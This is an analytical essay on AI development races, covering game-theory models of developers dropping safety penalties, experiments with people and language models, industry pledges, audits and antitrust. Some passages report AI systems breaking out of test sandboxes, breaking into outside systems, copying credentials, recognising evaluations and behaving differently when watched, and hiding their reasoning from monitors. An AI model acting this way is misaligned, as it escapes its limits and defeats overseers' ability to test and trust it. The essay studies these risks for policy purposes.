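When two strategies compete, one is more likely to take over if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to use either. Unsafe play can therefore spread even if all the developers would earn more if they all played safe. This analysis suits habits that spread through an industry better than it suits the deliberate decisions of three or four leading companies.

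### When the goal is near

In a near race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way, so the income drops out of the calculation. Two safe developers each earn an average of B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish in W/f rounds and each earn (1 − p)fB/(2W) per round. Safe play is better for both when

p > 1 − 1/f

An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, which is worth (1 − p)fB/W per round, and the safe one gets nothing. Against a rival equally likely to play either way, safe play earns more only when

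p > 1 − 1/(3f)

At f = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would all earn more if everyone played safe, but unsafe play spreads. Once the risk reaches 67%, the game is a stag hunt, in which a developer does best to play safe if its rival does. Imitation still favours unsafe play until the risk reaches 78%.

The 33% limit depends on measuring earnings per round, which rewards finishing early. That makes sense for companies that go straight into another race. If only the total prize mattered, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero, but unsafe play would still spread at risks up to 67%.

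Neither limit depends on q, the chance that an unsafe developer is found out, because a developer that is found out loses one round's income but keeps its prize. In one of Han and colleagues' simulations, unsafe play dominated at a setback risk of 60%, even though each unsafe round had a 50% chance of being discovered.

A conditionally safe developer loses the prize just as surely as one that always plays safe. It falls behind in the first round, then matches its rival's speed, so it never closes the gap.

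More competitors make the problem worse, since one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. With five developers, safe play spreads only when the risk exceeds 94%.

### When the goal is distant

In a distant race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, so a conditionally safe developer loses very little by falling behind in the first round, while exposure hurts an unsafe one. The table applies Han and colleagues' formulas to the main example.

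| Chance of being found out in each unsafe round | Always-safe play spreads against unsafe play if p is above | Conditionally safe play spreads against unsafe play if p is above | Developers earn more if all play safe when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 40% | 23% | 47% |
| 50% | 0% | 17% | 33% |

Copying a rival works much better than unconditional restraint if nobody can discover unsafe play. But when discovery is likely, unconditional restraint works better, because a safe developer gets the whole market whenever others discover its rival's unsafe play.

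Part of the advantage of conditional play in these formulas comes from the generous assumption that a conditionally safe developer never suffers a setback of its own, even if it ends up copying an unsafe rival. When Han and colleagues let an unsafe developer's setback also wipe out its rival's earnings, the 25% limit in the first row rises to 50%, because caution is worth less when a rival's setback can ruin a safe developer anyway.

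In the last column, with no discovery and a risk of 40%, conditionally safe play spreads even though the developers would earn more if they all played unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore make the unusual recommendation that policy should encourage risk-taking in this case. But they count only the developers' earnings. If dropping an impact penalty also causes users to lose files, the best level of restraint is higher than this calculation suggests.

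The market for coding agents looks more like a distant race, because companies earn money from every release and customers can leave after an accident. A race to build the first system that can automate AI research looks more like a near one.

### Developers with unequal influence

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated developers that race only against their neighbours in a network and copy only them. This hardly changed the results when every developer had the same number of neighbours. When a few had many neighbours and most had few, unsafe play became less common in near races where safe play was better for everyone.

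Much of this effect arises because well-connected developers compete in more races, so they earn more in total and others copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of races, the benefit nearly vanished.

They also made some developers play safe permanently, starting with the best connected. In distant races, committing one developer out of 1,000 to safe play was usually enough to make the whole population play safe, including in cases where the developers would have earned more from unsafe play.

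The network result is encouraging for a large developer that wants to set an example, but there are far fewer than 1,000 leading AI companies, and they all compete with one another. The result fits smaller companies better, since they may adopt a market leader's training methods without competing with every other developer.

### What people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this race online. They paired the participants and asked each one to run a company. In all, 340 people finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

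Safe play moved a company forward by 1 step per round and unsafe play by 1.5, with the same payments per round as in the first table. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player reached it only by playing unsafe in every round. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race.

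These are the expected earnings of a player who sticks to one kind of move, from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas:

| Choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe play is the better choice whether the rival is safe or unsafe. At 60% and 90%, two safe players earn far more than two unsafe ones, but a player facing an unsafe rival still earns more by being unsafe too. Against that rival, unsafe play earns about five times as much as safe play at 60%, but only slightly more at 90%.

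People chose unsafe play in 64.0% of decisions at 10% risk, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no significant difference, even though the penalty for winning unsafely was much heavier at 90%. They added the 10% group later. Its members chose unsafe play more often, but 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play was not significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

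The rival's last move best predicted a player's next move. With race position and the player's own last move held constant, a player who would choose the unsafe move half the time after the rival played safe would choose it about 70% of the time after the rival played unsafe. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their moves.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this result was barely significant, and only when the analysis included first moves. After other combinations of moves, the estimated effect was close to zero or reversed. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their planned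 tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and a player could avoid it altogether by losing the race. The results therefore can't show whether people would hold back to prevent a disaster that would hit everyone. The players' situation was closer to that of a developer whose customers leave after its agent deletes their files.

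The stakes were also small, since the 100-unit prize was worth £2. Company leaders with billions at stake might be more careful or more eager to win, and they would have advisers, investors and months to decide. The players saw every move their rival made, whereas developers rarely see how a rival trains.

### What language models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with seven language models and compared 60 players per model with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

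Each model also tended to repeat a few patterns. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into 11 patterns. People used all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of just two of them. Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to the best play according to the table of earnings. People varied much more at every level of risk.

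The models also differed in which factors best predicted their choices. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in predicting people's choices and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended mostly on the gap between the players and on the round. For two of the Gemini models, the level of risk mattered most. A model may therefore play unsafe about as often as people do but react quite differently to a rival.

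In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 16% with three players to 27% with four, then fell to 22% with five. These tests were small, and the payments changed with the number of players, so the results are weak evidence for or against Han and colleagues' prediction that more competitors make unsafe play more common.

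Instructions that described the leader of a model's company as risk-seeking rather than risk-averse raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Simulated races between language models are thus a poor substitute for evidence about how company leaders behave.

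### Which developer drops a penalty first

The keep-or-drop game gives a clearer reason than the experiment to expect a trailing developer to drop its penalties first. The following calculation is original and unpublished. Suppose one developer leads by 2.5 points, dropping the penalties adds 2.5 points, m is 0.4, and enmity is 1. If both developers keep their penalties, the leader wins 73% of the time.

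If the trailing developer drops its penalties alone, it draws level and raises its chance of winning from 27% to 50%. This is worthwhile if d, the chance that a winner without penalties causes a disaster, is below 0.46. If the leader drops its penalties alone, its chance rises only from 73% to 88%, which is worthwhile only if d is below 0.17.

At d = 0.25, the leader would not drop its penalties first. But once the trailing developer has caught up by dropping its own, the leader gets 0.55 by dropping its penalties and 0.50 by keeping them, so it drops them too. The leader then wins 73% of the time, as before, but every victory now carries a 25% risk of disaster. At d = 0.4, the trailing developer still drops its penalties and the leader keeps its own.

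In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find the same split between two states that can each pause work on superintelligence or keep racing. When the harm from a catastrophe is in a middle range, the leader pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it. In the cautious equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind also races until it catches up. Its racing adds no danger in that model, though it would with coding agents.

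A developer far behind has a similar incentive to drop its safety penalties but affects the race less. At 10 points behind, dropping them would raise its chance of winning from 1.8% to 4.7%. A close follower that drops a penalty is more likely to gain customers and to provoke the leader into doing the same.

### When matching a rival sustains restraint

The keep-or-drop game is a prisoner's dilemma, but developers can have reason to keep their safety penalties if they play it repeatedly and each copies what the other did last time. This assumes that they compete for a similar prize with every release and that a disaster destroys only that release's prize. At mc = 1 and d = 0.2, two equal developers each get 0.50 per release if both keep their penalties and 0.40 if both drop them. A developer that drops them alone gets 0.58.

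Dropping the penalties then gains a developer 0.08 once and loses it 0.10 in every later release. Keeping them is better if, after each release, the chance of another such release is at least 46%. This threshold falls to 31% if a disaster would also end all later competition. If instead the rival takes two releases to respond rather than one, the threshold rises from 46% to 68%.

This works only while future releases are valuable enough to protect. A developer that expects its next model to win the market permanently has no reason to fear a later response, which puts it in Han and colleagues' near race, where copying fails.

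In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a player who makes one unsafe move and then plays safe beats an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The rival could copy the unsafe move a round later, but would at best tie and would face the same risk.

Restraint is easier with safety penalties than in this game, because a player in the game keeps the progress it gains from unsafe play, while dropping a penalty mostly improves a developer's current model. If the developer restores the penalty in its next model, it should lose most of the advantage. Its lead is more likely to last if the better agent attracts customers who stay or helps build its successor. The developer would then stay ahead of rivals that only match its next choice.

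Strict matching also prolongs the damage when one developer wrongly concludes that its rival has dropped a penalty and drops its own. The two then take turns training without the penalty, and each averages 0.43 per release instead of 0.50.

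## Pledges, checks and common rules

Matching a rival release by release is slow, and it fails when a developer misreads what its rival has done. Developers could instead promise to keep their safety penalties, or accept a common rule that binds them all to one limit. The effect of a promise depends on how many developers make it.

### Why the last developer matters most

This example has three equal developers in the keep-or-drop game, with mc = 1, d = 0.2 and full enmity. The figures come from an original, unpublished calculation.

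| Developers that keep their penalties | Chance of disaster | Payoff to each that keeps them | Payoff to each that drops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | 0.27 |
| 1 | 16.9% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 11.5% | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.33 | – |

The first of the three developers to keep its penalties lowers the risk of disaster by about 3 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 11.5. A lone careful developer prevents a disaster only when it wins the race, and its caution cuts its chance of winning from 33% to 16%. A rule that covers two developers brings only 42% of the benefit of one that covers all three.

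All three developers would be better off under a common rule, with 0.33 each instead of 0.27. But a developer that kept its safety penalties while the other two dropped theirs would get 0.16, so none of them will keep its penalties without the others.

### Three labs with and without a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes a similar comparison for the speed of development. In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research during a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field.

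Slowing down gives safety research more time. Each extra month reduces the danger still ahead by about 8%, but also adds a month of exposure to the AI models already in use. Small cuts in research add little time, because computing power doubles every six months in the race model. A lab that halves its research share takes 22 months instead of 18.

The table shows what the labs choose under different conditions. The 37 months in the second row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

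| Condition | Compute used for capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

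The racing labs go faster than the common rule would allow for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives early takes customers from its rivals. Second, a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' businesses, but each lab counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

The contest can have this effect even when it is not fierce. In the model, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are evenly matched.

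The share of the race explained by the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after making each lab count all the danger from its own research. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If each lab already counts all the danger from its own research, the risk starts at 33%, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. The forces multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes will take more risk for any given commercial gain.

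The contest also accounts for less of the race when the danger is smaller. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when this is done first and 20% when it is done second, an average of 44%. Most of the race then comes from each lab's disregard for its rivals' losses.

These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 69 months are therefore a result calculated from inputs that include the assumed 18 months. No contest strength reproduces the assumed race if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%.

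The result also depends on how decisive the contest is. If it is half as decisive, the labs take 29 months and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they take less than 15 months and the risk is 81%. In every case Gan reports, a common rule is slower and safer than the race, so the direction of the result is much firmer than the numbers.

### How rivals respond when one lab slows

If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows alone to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Milder restraint by one lab achieves only a slightly larger share, 28% to 30%, of the reduction from applying the same limit to every lab.

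| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Gan finds that when one of N labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. With three labs, the threshold is three times that business, which is the value of the prize in Gan's main case, so rivals there do not react to a slight slowdown. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times that business for rivals to slow down, so a lab that hopes to lead by example could make its rivals speed up slightly.

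The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is more hopeful about stopping alone. In remarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Irving argues that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that each lab should stop whatever the others do, and that one lab's decision to stop makes it easier for the next. In the keep-or-drop game, he is in effect claiming that d is above the upper limit. If Irving is right about the danger, a developer has reason to stop even without a promise from its rivals. The disagreement is then about how dangerous the technology is, and a developer that estimates a lower d will keep racing.

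Gan's model does not include training penalties, but their effect on capability could be represented in it as a delay. If full-strength penalties delayed a lab's progress by a month, its chance of winning against two rivals otherwise level with it would fall from 33.3% to 31.7%. A one-year delay would lower it to 17%.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

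- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

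Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its own pace. A lab that passes every audit still gains as much as before from arriving early.

In the model, audits can help only by increasing or improving safety work, and the labs offset part of that help, which is another case of risk compensation. If every lab must put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk is 4%. If audits instead make safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

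Gan's argument is sound for speed but does not settle what audits could do for penalties. In Gan's model, safety effort does not hurt a lab's prospects, because the extra compute comes out of customer services, which do not affect the lab's payoff. A restraint penalty does lower a developer's chance of winning, so developers have a reason to weaken it that Gan's labs lack. But an auditor could inspect a penalty, so audits might protect penalties even if they did nothing about speed.

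The accord's wording is specific enough for auditors to use. Its first layer calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This covers an agent copying login credentials without permission, a harm that customers rarely notice and will pay little to prevent.

But an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work as intended takes those intentions as given. A developer that halved the weight on its impact penalty could pass if the weaker penalty worked as the developer expected. The audit would protect the penalty only if the companies agreed at their meetings on a minimum standard for agents' behaviour and the auditors tested against it.

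Failing the audit would also need to have serious enough consequences to deter developers. In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma with mc = 1 and d = 0.2, a developer that drops the penalties while its rival keeps them raises its payoff from 0.50 to 0.585. If a developer caught doing this forfeits the prize, a 15% chance of being caught is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and a 33% chance makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. If the only consequence is a fine worth a tenth of the prize, the chance of being caught must be 85% for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium.

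The accord sets no fines and does not require companies to publish audit results. Only the board committee could impose consequences, and its company faces the same competition as before. The accord states that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. A law with fines and a shared minimum would bring the accord much closer to a common rule on penalties, but developers could still go as fast as they liked.

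### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers had already published their own commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

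In a repeated-race model, this is a partial form of matching. It could deter a rival from dropping its safeguards, since the rival knows that OpenAI may follow and cancel some of its advantage. It also lets one careless developer weaken safeguards at another.

How far OpenAI could loosen its safeguards depends mainly on the third condition. If the least careful developer determines the total risk, as in Polborn's model, the condition would let OpenAI loosen them almost to its rival's level, because doing so would add no risk. If each company's agents cause separate harm, any loosening adds to the total, and the condition should rule it out.

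Most restraint penalties fall outside the framework. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so deleting project folders is unlikely to qualify, even on a large scale. The framework does include the ability to resist shutdown, in a category for models that can survive and copy themselves. But the 2025 version treated that category as a research topic, without the thresholds and required safeguards that apply to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

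Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction as OpenAI's clause. In 2023 it promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. In version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do. The race models predict this change, which is also more honest than keeping an unconditional promise that the company expected to break.

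Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Such a strict ranking corresponds to penalty weights so high that no task reward can make up for a violation. If Microsoft trained models to follow the ranking literally, it would accept any resulting loss of capability, whatever its rivals did. The models would also need a reliable way to recognise who may give orders, or anyone could halt them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027, so the ranking has not yet been tested under competition.

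### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI had to apply its own framework sooner. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, describes the response. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Many of Astra's other workloads remained paused until they could meet stricter security requirements.

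Some of the changes directly concern restraint in training. OpenAI said it was improving its reward models, which score an agent's attempts, to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training on more situations in which a model could do harm by interacting with outside systems. Both changes strengthen something close to an impact penalty.

OpenAI now also uses automated monitors to watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It puts the overhead at about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A developer with a fixed supply of computing power would therefore have about 17% less for the models themselves, which would give a rival without such monitors an advantage.

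The episode shows that a leading developer can restrain itself without a common rule. It is weaker evidence that developers will restrain themselves under competition, because OpenAI acted after a public failure and as danger was rising, conditions in which the race models also predict more caution. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the company had not gone far enough. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Sanders reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of their earlier promises to stop and told them that the critical threshold had been reached. OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it decides for itself when they are adequate.

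### The calls to pace the frontier

During 2026, people in the industry began to ask for something closer to a common rule. In an open letter, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on ways to pace frontier AI. In September, Amodei called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

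The letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate pause. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed it, says the slowdown many signatories have in mind is temporary and would still allow faster progress than today's. Samuel Hammond, another policy writer, proposes an industry agreement under which companies would share safety practices, pay for an independent body to test their models and monitor their internal use, and follow a protocol for coordinated delays.

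Pacing releases could indirectly make developers more likely to keep restraint penalties. With more time between releases, developers could look for penalties that reduce capability less, and missing one release would matter less if rivals could not get far ahead in the meantime.

Limiting only speed could also give developers more reason to weaken safety penalties. If a common rule fixed how much computing power every developer may use for research, weakening a penalty would be one of the few ways left to gain an advantage. Under Gan's common rule, all labs arrive together, so even a small gain would decide who is ahead. A rule on pace therefore needs to be paired with a rule on how agents behave, and the accord's audits would likewise need a rule on pace.

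### What can be checked from outside

A common rule works only if someone can tell whether developers follow it. Anyone with access to a released agent can test its behaviour, for example by putting a user's unfinished edits in its way, giving it a budget, or interrupting it. But only the company can see the training reward, and outsiders can't reliably infer it from behaviour, because a change in an agent's instructions can look like a change in its training.

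System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give outsiders a partial view. Outsiders could use OpenAI's cards to follow one impact penalty through several Codex releases, but only because OpenAI chose to run the test and publish the scores. A developer that wanted to hide a weaker penalty could stop reporting the test or replace it with an easier one.

Government reviews do not necessarily tell the public more. In a September 2026 letter to President Trump, the AI policy advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework was confidential, so outsiders could not see what a review examined.

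Tests also become less informative when a model can recognise them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

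In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the model behaved better because of its suspicion, but if models do, test results could be misleading. Suppose a hypothetical agent oversteps its task in 10% of ordinary sessions but in only 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of about 1.4%, roughly a seventh of the rate in ordinary sessions.

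The same institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. A model may therefore recognise a test without its visible reasoning showing this. Records of ordinary use would avoid much of this problem, but they belong to the developer and its customers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to give outsiders internal access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

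OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each group's work. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Insiders can learn things about penalties that outside tests can't reveal. A rival needs thousands of trials to detect a weaker interruption penalty, but an evaluator who can read the training settings would immediately see that its weight had been halved, even before training finished.

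Evaluators can see those settings only if the terms of their access allow it. An assessor allowed to examine only a finished model's behaviour is not much better placed than an outside tester with good tools. Longer publication delays also make dropping a penalty more profitable, because rivals take longer to find out.

Checking the weight of the safety penalty is not enough, because a developer could keep it unchanged and still apply the penalty to fewer training tasks, loosen the program that detects violations, or remove cautionary instructions after training. Evaluators would also need to trace the penalty's effect from the reward to the released agent and compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real sessions.

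A common rule would also work better if it limited behaviour rather than fixing a penalty weight. A weight of 0.3 has a different effect for a developer whose tasks earn 1 point than for one whose tasks earn 10. A rule could instead allow an agent to delete files outside its task in, for example, fewer than 1% of a set of difficult test sessions. About 300 sessions in a row without such a deletion would establish this with 95% confidence, while a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000. Evaluators inside the company could then check that the developer had not trained the agent on those sessions.

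Neither arrangement is yet a common rule. Each company chose its own evaluators and terms, and a rival can keep its secrets by letting no evaluators in. The arrangements could still help, because a developer that lets others see its training gives rivals a reason to believe it will keep its safety penalties.

### Whether competitors may agree on restraint

Agreements among competitors can break antitrust law, which forbids companies from colluding to restrict competition. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

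Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman replied, in effect, that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman's point holds for many of the measures that would protect penalties. A developer can strengthen its own penalties, publish its methods and give evaluators access without an agreement with a rival. Problems arise when all the developers have to promise to accept the same limit, which is the most valuable step according to the race models.

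US law does not treat all such promises alike. Gan notes that Department of Justice guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan suggests distinguishing safety standards and limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring have warned that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, even though its commitments do not cover speed.

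An agreement on a minimum level of restraint looks more like a safety standard than an agreement to slow down does, because each company could still release whatever it liked as soon as its agents met the limit. A plaintiff could reply that the companies had agreed to sell less capable agents. That argument would be weakest against a limit on deleting customers' files, which protects buyers. It would be stronger against an interruption penalty, which mostly benefits people outside the market and leaves buyers with a slightly less capable agent.

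A government can avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. A law could also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement. In the game with three developers, bringing in the last one removes more than half of the risk.
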